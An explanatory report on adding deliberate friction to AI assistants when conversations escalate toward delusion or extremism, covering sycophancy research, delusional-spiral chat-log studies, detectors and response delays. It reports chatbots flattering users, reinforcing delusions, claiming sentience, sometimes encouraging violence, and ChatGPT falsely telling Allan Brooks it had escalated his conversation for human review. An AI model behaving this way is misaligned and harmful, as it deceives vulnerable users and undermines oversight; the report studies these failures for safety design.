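# Deliberate friction in AI assistants when conversations escalate toward extremes

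## What other people's reactions once did, and what friction could replace

Deliberate friction in an AI assistant is a delay, extra step, limit or interruption that designers add to make an action slower or harder. Designers usually try to remove such obstacles, but friction is proposed for conversations that escalate, in which the user, the assistant or both move over many messages toward more extreme belief, stronger certainty or harmful action. The extremes considered here are violent or hateful ideology, conspiracy belief and delusional conviction. People moving toward these extremes used to do so partly in front of others, who argued, lost patience or stopped calling. An assistant that replies privately and at any hour removes most of that resistance, and friction is meant to restore some of it.

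Suppose a man loses a promotion to a colleague born abroad and concludes that his employer is replacing people like him. He first takes this to his friends, which means waiting until they are free on Friday and picking a good moment to bring it up. One friend agrees that the firm treated him badly. Another has worked with the colleague and thinks the better candidate won. A third changes the subject, and some weeks later he notices that she has stopped inviting him to things. If he wants to talk to people who believe the employer is replacing people like him, he has to go and find them.

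Now he takes the same grievance to a chatbot at one in the morning. He types it exactly as he feels it and gets an answer in seconds. The answer may well contradict him, but he can reword the question, open a new chat or keep arguing until four, and nobody he knows will think less of him.

### What a community supplies

The friends imposed what can be called community costs: the disagreement, loss of standing, delay and effort that people face when they voice extreme views to others. These served four separate functions. The first was delay, since anger may cool during the wait until Friday. The second was effort, because finding a listener takes work, and finding a sympathetic one for an unpopular view takes much more. The third was independent information, which came from the friend who knew the colleague and whose judgement did not depend on the man's own account. The fourth was consequences,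 as when the invitations stopped. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, uses the term "social moderation" for the corrective influence of disagreement and social norms, which private exchanges with an AI model may lack.

Everyday quarrels give a rough measure of how much a chatbot's reaction can differ from a crowd's. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, the models could differ from the crowd in only one direction, but 51% is still a large share. In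 an example from this research published by Stanford University (2026), a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model's reply attributed the deception to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

The same team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with either a sycophantic model, which tended to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, or a non-sycophantic one. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic model's replies also mentioned the other party less often. A later version under the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments and 2,405 people. The disputes were low-stakes,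 chosen partly to spare participants distress, and none involved someone drifting toward an ideology, but the experiments do isolate the effect of losing the disagreement a friend might offer.

Real cases of extreme escalation are few and harder to interpret. In 2021 a man set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor after a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion chatbot (one that its maker sells as a friend or partner). Dukić and colleagues note that the chatbot validated a fantasy that was already growing, but did not explicitly advocate terrorism. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* (2026) recounts a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died in October 2025. The family alleges that Google's Gemini convinced him that federal agents were watching him and sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a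 truck, which never appeared. Google described the conversations as part of a lengthy role-play. That account mentions no recruiter or extremist forum. It is impossible to know whether friends would have stopped either man.

### Where other people restrain, and where they push

The premise that other people hold extremism back needs testing, because it is only partly true.

One dissenter can make people much less likely to conform. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) recounts experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which a subject had to say which of three lines matched another in length. The other seven people in the room worked for Asch. Subjects normally erred less than 1% of the time, but they erred 36.8% of the time when the others agreed on a plainly wrong line. If one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by three-quarters. Errors also fell sharply when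 subjects could answer in private, so some of them had never believed the wrong answer and did not want to stand out.

Asch also found that people made no extra errors when only one person disagreed with them. This offers little reassurance about a lone chatbot, because Asch's confederates gave no reasons for their answers, while a chatbot will give as many reasons as the user asks for.

The same sensitivity appears with prejudice. In the two experiments of *Reducing the Expression of Racial Prejudice*, people who heard others condemn racism then voiced more strongly antiracist opinions than people who heard others accept it. Hearing acceptance also left people less antiracist than hearing nobody. It made no difference whether participants gave their own opinions publicly or privately, or how many others spoke, so a single voice can evidently move people in either direction.

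Fear of losing standing works differently. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area and offered each a cash bonus for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They promised half of them anonymity and gave the other half reason to think that participants from their area would see their names. They also told each person one of two true facts about the 2016 election, either that Hillary Clinton had won the county or that Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. Among people who read that Clinton had won, 30% authorised the donation in private and 20% in public. Among those who read that Trump had won, 31% did so in private and 33% in public.

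So reputation suppressed about a third of the donations, but only while people believed that their neighbours disapproved, and it did not change the private rate. A conversation with an assistant resembles the private condition. On this evidence, having no audience would free people to voice a view they already hold without making them hold it more strongly. The worry about chatbots also requires that voicing the view to something that answers back strengthens it, which the Pittsburgh experiment did not test.

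People also impose these penalties less often than they expect to, so the friend who withdraws her invitations may be the exception. *How would you respond if you heard a racist slur?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes an experiment at York University in Canada in which students overheard a white actor use a slur about a black actor. Students who only imagined the scene predicted that they would choose the black actor as a partner for a task. A majority of those who witnessed it chose the white actor, and they did so more often than students who had heard no slur, according to Scientific American.

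*Social Media and Xenophobia* links wider use of social media in Russia to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist feeling already ran high. The effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, as one would expect if social media helped like-minded people find each other. A chatbot also removes the effort of finding a sympathetic listener, but it doesn't supply accomplices, so the finding applies only in part. None of these studies isolates the effect of delay.

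A large body of work on like-minded groups is evidence against all this. Group polarization is the tendency of people who deliberate together to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. J.A.F. Stoner came across it in the 1960s while studying risk. Stoner gave management students twelve dilemmas, such as whether someone with a secure job should leave it for a new company with an uncertain future. They answered alone, then as a group that had to be unanimous, then alone again. Twelve of thirteen groups moved toward greater risk. In the final private answers, 39% of opinions were riskier than at first, 16% were more cautious and 45% were unchanged. Later researchers found dilemmas that reliably moved groups toward caution. They also found that a group's initial leaning sets the direction of the shift, and that a stronger leaning tends to produce a larger shift. White participants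 inclined to racial prejudice gave more prejudiced answers after talking among themselves, and those inclined against it gave less prejudiced ones.

Sunstein gives two explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme. People adjust their positions to be well regarded by the group, and they hear mostly arguments for going further in the direction they already lean. The second mechanism may not need a group. An assistant that keeps supplying arguments for the side the user already favours would create the same imbalance, though this is an inference from research on in-person groups. Sunstein (2009), in *Going to Extremes*, also suggests that enclaves already inclined to violence might move sharply toward it once they cut themselves off from others.

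Discussion need not polarize, however. The political scientist James Fishkin brings together people with varied views and gives them materials that set out competing claims. These groups show no systematic drift to extremes.

Communities have restrained some people and radicalised others, depending largely on who was in them. The man in the example was lucky to have a friend who knew the colleague. If all his friends had shared his grievance, he would have been better off talking to an assistant that disagreed with him than to them.

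Other people's reactions may also have provided only modest restraint. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies and found that most risk and protective factors had small or very small relationships with radical attitudes, intentions or behaviour. We therefore shouldn't expect any single substitute for those reactions to do a great deal. Fewer than 1% of people with radical views ever commit radical violence, so any effect on violence will be very hard to see.

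### Friction as a design idea

Friction has a longer history in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use machines. Designers used the word for any point of difficulty, and the standard advice was to remove it. A minority disagreed, and some of them developed "slow technology" and "reflective design" to make people stop and think. One artwork, Chatterbox, recombined an office's emails into new sentences and displayed them on a screen for the staff to ponder. Other designers built deliberately uncomfortable or unfriendly systems.

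*Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* (Cox, Gould, Cecchinato and two colleagues, 2016) argued for something much smaller, a "microboundary", which is a small obstacle before an action, usually a short delay, that gives a person a moment to reflect. The theory behind it divides thought into a fast, automatic mode and a slow, deliberate one, and the obstacle is meant to prompt a switch to the second. The paper compares this to freezing a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still use the card, but has to wait for it to thaw and may reconsider the purchase. Some of the evidence is that people copying numbers made fewer mistakes when the font was harder to read, and that short lockouts, which stop a user from proceeding for a moment, made people more attentive. When lockouts lasted too long, people went off to do something else. The paper left open whether people get used to microboundaries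 and stop noticing them, and *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction* (Gould, Chuang and colleagues, 2021) was still asking the field to agree on its research questions.

Friction differs in two ways when it is applied to beliefs rather than data entry. First, the frozen credit card helps someone who would decide against a purchase after thinking it over. But a person deep in a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen a false belief together, may have thought about little else for weeks and could use the pause to build the case further. Second, people chose several of the obstacles that Cox and colleagues describe. Office workers, for example, installed a second email app so that they would not drift into work messages on a Saturday night. Someone in an escalating conversation usually hasn't asked for such help.

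Friction also needs to be distinguished from obstruction that serves the company. Cox and colleagues contrast microboundaries with dark patterns, which keep users on autopilot to steer them into things they may not want. That contrast misses some cases, because a firm that hides its cancellation page behind six screens is also adding steps. A better test is whose purpose the obstacle serves. A message limit that disappears when the user pays is a sales device, even if it also restrains use.

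### Five measures against four functions

Designers have five broad measures. Slowing puts a delay or extra step before a message, or asks the user to reconsider it. Capping limits how many messages or minutes a person may use. Interrupting includes break reminders, which the user can dismiss, and cooling-off periods, which impose a wait. Redirecting challenges the conversation's premise or points the user to other people and services. Ending closes the conversation to further messages from the user. The table shows what each measure could restore if it works as intended.

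| Measure | Delay | Effort | Independent information | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Yes, a little per message | Slight | None; the user reconsiders with the same facts | None |
| Capping | Yes, once the user reaches the limit | Some, if the user looks for another way to continue | None | None if the limit is the same whatever the user writes |
| Interrupting | Yes if enforced, optional if a reminder | Slight | Only if the user talks to someone during the break | None |
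| Redirecting | Little | Little | Yes, most of all when it leads to another person | Only if the user cares what that person thinks |
| Ending | Brief if a new chat is open to the user | Some; the user has to start again | A bare signal of disapproval | Lost access, which is weaker than lost standing |

Software can easily add delay and effort, but independent information is harder to provide. An assistant's challenge often comes from the same system that was agreeing with the user ten minutes earlier, and the user may reasonably wonder why the later answer deserves more trust.

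Consequences are even harder to reproduce. People in Pittsburgh held back because their neighbours might find out. A company would have to let other people see private conversations to have the same effect, and users who knew this might well take their grievances to a more private service.

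## Recognising that a conversation is escalating

Friction aimed only at escalating conversations requires a detector, unlike a message limit or break reminder that applies to everyone. Its designers have to decide what the detector should look for. Checking only for the obvious signs, false statements by the assistant and illness in the user, could miss harmful conversations, because a conversation can badly mislead someone without either.

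### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with a mathematical model. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes their mind by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what they assume about its source. The user is trying to decide between two answers to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% probability. The conversation then repeats four steps.

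1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices that opinion 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two pieces, picked at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
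4. The user updates on the reply, assuming that it was impartial.

The chatbot's rule is to favour whichever answer about vaccines the user gave last. In the simulations, vaccines are safe. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were unsafe.

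Simulated users almost never became deluded when the chatbot was impartial. The rate was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was, half the users became deluded. Which users did so depended on chance, because a user who happened to voice a doubt got support for it, then voiced it more often and got more support. To isolate the effect of this loop, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of what the user thought. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic one at every level of invention.

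They then tested two remedies. The first stops the chatbot from inventing facts, though it can still choose the true fact that best suits the user. This made spirals rarer, but even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The second warns the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. The user then estimates how sycophantic it is while weighing the question, and spirals much less often. The warning works least well against moderate sycophancy, because constant flattery is easy to notice. Even with both remedies, spirals were significantly more common once a fifth of replies were sycophantic. When users had been warned, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts did more harm than one that could invent them, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

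A detector that only checks replies for factual errors would therefore miss some spirals. Detectors also shouldn't treat a user's suspicion of the chatbot as a sign that the user is safe. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

The model's percentages are not forecasts about people, because its user has no other source of information and discusses a single question for 100 rounds without leaving. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány et al., 2026) describes a feedback loop that works through the cognitive biases of vulnerable users, which is probably closer to many real cases. The model shows that the loop doesn't require biases or vulnerability.

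### A worked example

A simpler case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the man who lost his promotion begins to wonder whether a secret group is directing his employer to replace people like him. He puts the odds at 1 to 50, or about 2%. He thinks each agreeing reply from a chatbot is one and a half times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model gives each reply the same ratio (3/5 divided by 2/5).

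Each agreeing reply multiplies his odds by 1.5. The last column shows how confident he would be if a trusted friend disagreed at that point, assuming he thought the friend was ten times as likely to disagree if the belief were false than if it were true (a ratio of 1/10).

| Agreeing replies | His odds | His belief | His belief after one friend disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 50 | 2% | 0.2% |
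| 5 | 1 to 6.6 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% | 10% |
| 20 | 67 to 1 | 98.5% | 87% |

His mistake is giving each agreeing reply a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the chatbot would have agreed whatever the truth was, the ratio is 1, and twenty such replies should leave his probability at 2%.

Delay alone changes nothing in the table. If he has to wait an hour for each reply, he still reaches 54% after ten, unless he spends the hours talking to someone or asking himself whether the replies deserve so much weight. A cap of five replies stops him at 13%, but only until he can start again. One objection from the friend takes him from 54% to about 10%, but six more agreeing replies would undo that.

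The same objection that brings him down to 10% after ten replies leaves him 87% sure after twenty, so the later a detector notices the problem, the harder it is for any dissenter to change his mind. Real people will differ from these figures in both directions. Most would discount the fifteenth repetition of the same point, so their confidence would rise more slowly. Some would also stop trusting the friend, and the objection would then have little effect.

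### Signs in real conversations

The most detailed evidence about real spirals comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study. The researchers collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. After reading the logs, a team that included a psychiatrist drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient or a user's thought of violence. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. The researchers checked 560 of its labels by hand and agreed with 77.9%.

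More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The team found only 82 messages in which users voiced violent thoughts. The chatbot encouraged or facilitated the violence in a third of these cases and discouraged it in a sixth.

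Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82 because a minority were very long. The researchers predicted how much of the conversation remained after each message, adjusting for how far through the conversation it appeared. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after a message without it. Conversations also went on longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. It is unclear whether romance keeps people talking or whether people who talk for a very long time become romantic.

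All the participants in Moore and colleagues' study had reported harm, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no evidence of delusion. Without a comparison group of contented heavy users, designers of a detector can't tell from this study which signs distinguish harmed users from contented ones. The researchers also warn against using their codes to classify conversations as delusional. The common themes were pseudoscientific discoveries and sentient AI, and a conversation drifting toward hateful ideology may look different.

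In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from the same project to test whether chatbots influenced these users or merely echoed delusions they would have developed anyway. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds of later ones by an amount that fades from turn to turn. The model fitted the logs significantly worse when it assumed that chatbots had no influence on users.

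Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it became the stronger of the two after about two turns. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's earlier messages influencing its later ones. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, this effect multiplied the odds of another delusional statement by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, because the user sets the delusion in motion and the chatbot sustains it by staying consistent with itself.

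Their evidence is about which messages came first, and something they did not measure, such as a user's lack of sleep, could have driven both sides. An experiment that tried to induce delusions in people would be unethical, but researchers can experiment on the chatbot's half of the exchange. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 of these users and recorded the next reply. Every model produced less delusional and less sycophantic content than the original chatbots had. But when GPT-5.4 received more of the preceding conversation, it produced more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often.

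Both results suggest that a detector should track the assistant's replies as closely as the user's messages. An assistant that has spent an hour endorsing a theory is more likely to endorse it again, whatever the user says next.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours over about three weeks, which averages roughly 14 hours a day.

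Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that Adler ran them through classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that OpenAI had developed and released during research with MIT. The classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem, but that the signal did not feed into the rest of its safety process.

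The percentages are striking, but Adler chose a transcript that he already knew had ended badly. Assistants often agree with people, so judging whether 85% is alarming also requires the figure for an ordinary conversation, such as one about planning a kitchen. The case is stronger evidence that a company can have a usable signal and fail to act on it.

The clearest signal came from Brooks himself. When he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself, and it claimed to have sent the conversation for urgent human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the "severe psychological impact" on him, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT called him. Training support staff to recognise such messages would be a cheap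 way to detect these cases with few false alarms, although in this case the spiral was already over. OpenAI responded that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the system handles distress.

A second chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing the story. A press account excerpted by Longreads explains that Gemini identified the story as false because it received the whole fantastic scenario in a single message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece. This fits the flywheel explanation, and it is also a reason to use a separate system for detection, one that has no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with.

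### What a detector could measure

The simplest detector reads one message at a time. It can catch explicit threats, but these may come very late. In April 2025 Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizoaffective disorder, told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood". Nolan recounts that the first replies appeared to encourage him, before safety filters took effect and the chatbot urged him to get help. Police shot Taylor dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

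*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, built by a Microsoft team, for less obvious signs. It searches the assistant's replies for eight behaviours, including claims to be conscious, pleas for the user to stay and promises to agree unconditionally. A lightweight classifier screens every reply and passes suspicious ones to a language model, and the detector flags a reply only if both agree. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of its flags on test replies labelled by a person were correct, and it found 76% of the cases it should have flagged. It flagged 14.9% of replies in logs from the Stanford participants, compared with 1.5% in a broad sample of ordinary conversations.

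That is a useful contrast, but the eight behaviours are mostly about chatbots posing as people or making users attached to them. None covers conspiracy theories or hatred. An assistant could spend all night helping the man elaborate his theory of a plot against him, in a neutral and professional tone, without triggering a flag. Fiction, by contrast, causes false alarms. In conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, the language model on its own flagged more than a quarter of replies for claiming a physical body, and most of those contained stage directions like those role-players put between asterisks.

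Akpinar and colleagues read only the assistant's replies, partly to protect privacy, since users' own words are more sensitive. But Moore and colleagues found that 36.3% of chatbot messages in their logs were reflective summaries of what the user had just said, so a detector reading those replies would still learn much of it.

A second option is to follow the trend across turns. *AI Psychosis* (2026) argues for this because replies that look harmless one by one can add up to a pattern of reinforcement. The Microsoft results support the approach. Once a behaviour had appeared in a reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next one, so several flags close together mean more than the same number scattered over a month. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, propose a method that needs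 more computation, in which a large model rereads and reassesses the entire dialogue at every turn.

Trends can mislead as well. Dukić and colleagues recorded rising risk scores over ten turns in their audit of extremist conversations, but *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found a group of simulated conversations in which the chatbot's behaviour got worse and then recovered. A detector that reacts to the first rise will interrupt some conversations that would have recovered anyway, while one that waits for a long, steady climb will not act until the man in the example is nearer 98% than 13%.

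Following a trend intrudes on privacy more than checking a single reply, because a system must process the whole conversation, including what the user has revealed about their health, politics and family. Mehta and colleagues point out that their analysis needs only a yes-or-no label for each message. A company could label messages as they arrive and run the trend analysis on the labels, which would expose less text, although the labelling would still require reading each message.

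Researchers have been forecasting trouble in conversations between people for longer than in conversations with chatbots. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), by Justine Zhang and colleagues, compared discussions between Wikipedia editors that began civilly but ended in a personal attack with similar ones that stayed civil. From the first comment and reply alone, software could predict which discussions would end in an attack more often than chance, though less often than human readers could. Discussions that opened with thanks or hedged opinions were more likely to stay civil, while those that opened with blunt questions or sentences starting with "you" were more likely to end in an attack. *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019), a successor by Jonathan Chang and Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, introduced a model that updated its forecast after each new comment, as a detector for chatbots would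 need to.

The method carries over to chatbots better than the cues do, because Wikipedia editors fall out with each other, whereas the user and the chatbot in a delusional spiral get on extremely well. Warmth and gratitude, which are good signs on a talk page, might accompany the worst conversations with a chatbot. The outcome is also harder to label. Anyone can see a personal attack in the text, but a user's beliefs have to be inferred from their messages, and people write things they don't believe.

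Hours of use can be measured without reading any messages. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* mentions a lawsuit in which ChatGPT allegedly answered 1,460 messages from one manic user within 48 hours, or one every two minutes. Anyone could see from that count alone that something was wrong, and Brooks's 14 hours a day would also have stood out. But plenty of programmers and novelists also use an assistant for long hours, so time works best as a reason to look more closely at other signs. The total has to cover all of a user's chats, because half the conversations in the Stanford logs were no longer than 14 messages. Tracking time also intrudes on privacy even when the content stays unread, since the record reveals when a person sleeps and whether they use the assistant during working hours.

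Memory across chats is the most revealing signal and the most intrusive. A detector limited to one chat has no record of the user's earlier ones. One Stanford participant had the chatbot write a message that was supposed to preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. Linking those conversations would have shown that the delusion was weeks old, even though each one was new.

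To do that, a company has to keep a lasting record of how extreme or deluded it judges a named customer to be. If that record leaked, or if an employer, a court or a government demanded it, the harm would be far worse than with a record of usage times. Mehta and colleagues warn that similar methods could be used to profile vulnerable people or exploit their worst moments to keep them engaged. There is also little evidence of the benefit. *DelusionEval* did not include memory systems, so it cannot show how much they worsen the problem or help detect it. A short-lived record kept on the user's own device would reduce the risk, but it would miss anyone who switches devices.

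### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good detector faces a base-rate problem, because the conversations it is meant to detect are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) initially estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* cites the 0.07% figure alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed, which implies about 560,000 people a week.

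Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people who show these signs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 100,000 weekly users, 70 show the signs and the detector flags 63 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,930, or about 999 people, so roughly 6% of its 1,062 alarms are correct. Across 800 million users, it would raise about eight million false alarms a week.

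This is the same calculation the man was doing with his odds. An alarm from this detector is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90, but the starting odds are about 1 to 1,400, so an alarm only raises them to about 1 to 16. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, where it compares the task to screening for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of real cases.

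At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.94% for half the alarms to be right. None of the detectors described here has been shown to come close to that in ordinary use. Precision figures from research look better because of the samples the researchers used. The system in Mehta and colleagues' study was right about two-thirds of the time when it labelled a user's message delusional, but the logs came from people known to have had delusions. Two members of Moore and colleagues' team reread the 133 user messages that Gemini had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed 82. Both figures would be lower in the general population, so Mehta and colleagues call their own system unsuitable for population screening or automated enforcement.

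A second check helps if it is independent of the first. Sending all 1,062 flagged users to another detector of the same quality would leave about 57 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 85% would be correct. It would also miss 13 of the original 70 true alarms. In practice, the two detectors would share many mistakes. A novelist writing a paranoid narrator could easily trigger both. Combining different kinds of signal, such as a run of sycophantic replies and a sudden loss of sleep, should work better than having two language models read the same text.

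The 0.07% estimate also only roughly measures the problem. It counts signs of psychosis and mania, whether or not the conversation contributed to them, and would miss someone who calmly talks himself into a racial conspiracy theory. OpenAI produced the figure with an imperfect detector, and notes that at such low prevalence small changes in measurement can shift it significantly. If escalation in the wider sense is ten times as common, a detector that is right in 6% of its alarms at 0.07% prevalence would be right in about 39%. It would be right in far fewer than 6% if designers used it to predict violence, which very few people with radical views commit.

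When a detector wrongly flags sixteen people for each one it rightly flags, an alarm can justify only friction that those sixteen could put up with. The designer can add more friction when the detector judges the assistant instead of the user. Sycophantic replies are common, so alarms about them will more often be right, and a mistaken alarm only makes the answer slightly less agreeable, without suggesting that anything is wrong with the user. But this kind of detector misses escalation that happens without sycophancy. It would raise no alarm at four in the morning if the assistant had been disagreeing sensibly for three hours while the man grew more certain with every reply.

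## Slowing each message with a delay, an extra step or a request to reconsider

Slowing a single message is the mildest kind of friction, so it suits alarms that are usually wrong. If each of the 999 people wrongly flagged in the earlier calculation waited ten seconds once, they would lose less than three hours in total. The effect on the 63 people who were rightly flagged is harder to predict.

Designers can slow an exchange before the user's message is sent or before the assistant's reply appears. Most of the evidence comes from activities such as opening Instagram, insulting a stranger or writing a short essay, which are quite different from arguing with a chatbot about a conspiracy.

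### Waiting time

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing and advice tasks. Each reply began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. The wait made no difference to how many prompts people sent. But people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies as more thoughtful (about 6.1 on a seven-point scale) than people who waited 2 seconds (5.8). Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five described using the time productively, for example to plan their next question.

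This is discouraging if the hope is that a slow reply will make users think. After a delay, the man who lost his promotion would get the same agreeable answer about a secret group, and he might think the assistant had considered it carefully. The effect in the experiment was only a third of a point, so the harm would probably be small, but there is no sign of an offsetting benefit.

Earlier research recounted in *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that people judged algorithms' predictions to be less accurate when they were slow, and relied on them less. The suggested reason is that people think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they see slowness as a fault. Users may well expect a question about a hidden plot to be hard, and would then be more likely to read a delay as deliberation.

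Long waits put some people off. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models. They compared answers that took longer than usual for their length with faster ones, and checked the result against days when the models' providers were congested. Typical waits of up to 40 seconds made almost no difference to whether visitors asked a second question. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the typical wait was nearly two minutes, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to ask one than in the fastest tenth. On average, 23% of visitors asked a second question, so only about one in six of those who would have continued stopped because of the longer wait. In 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use, where waits were much shorter, people were 2.2 points less likely to write again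 after the slowest tenth of replies than after the fastest tenth.

Most of these visitors had little at stake. Someone who believes he is about to expose a conspiracy would presumably sit through a longer wait, or switch to a service that answers immediately. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, a 2025 experiment with virtual characters, most participants said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest, which gives companies a commercial reason not to add delays.

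The French data also show that the way an answer appears affects how people judge it. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared almost at once instead of gradually. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version incorrect. The typing effect seems to give an answer some authority. A designer could remove it from replies that a detector flags as sycophantic, which would take none of the user's time. But this is untested, and it would also make any accurate reply among them less convincing.

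Time to reflect might help more before people commit to a view. In *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024), 100 people took different amounts of time to reflect before writing short comments on an issue. The optimal time was measured in minutes, and extra time mainly helped people who would otherwise have taken less. A user who has already spent hours developing a theory is unlikely to be one of them. In a second study, 72 people tried four ways of encouraging a pause, including a fixed time frame and an alert message. All four made people reflect for longer, but their effects on the quality of the discussion did not differ.

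*Delay, doubt, and decision* (2010) offers some evidence about why a pause changes a choice. In its two experiments, people induced to put off a decision became less likely to choose the option that most people choose. The proposed explanation is that people notice themselves hesitating and infer that they have doubts. An enforced delay may not work this way, because the user did not choose to hesitate. If it does, it could make someone torn between an ordinary explanation for a lost promotion and a conspiracy less likely to choose the ordinary one, because that is the one most people choose.

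### Required effort

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think for themselves before they accept an AI's advice, for instance by giving their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared such steps with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. The steps did significantly more to reduce overreliance on the AI, such as accepting a wrong recommendation. But people tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less. The steps most helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

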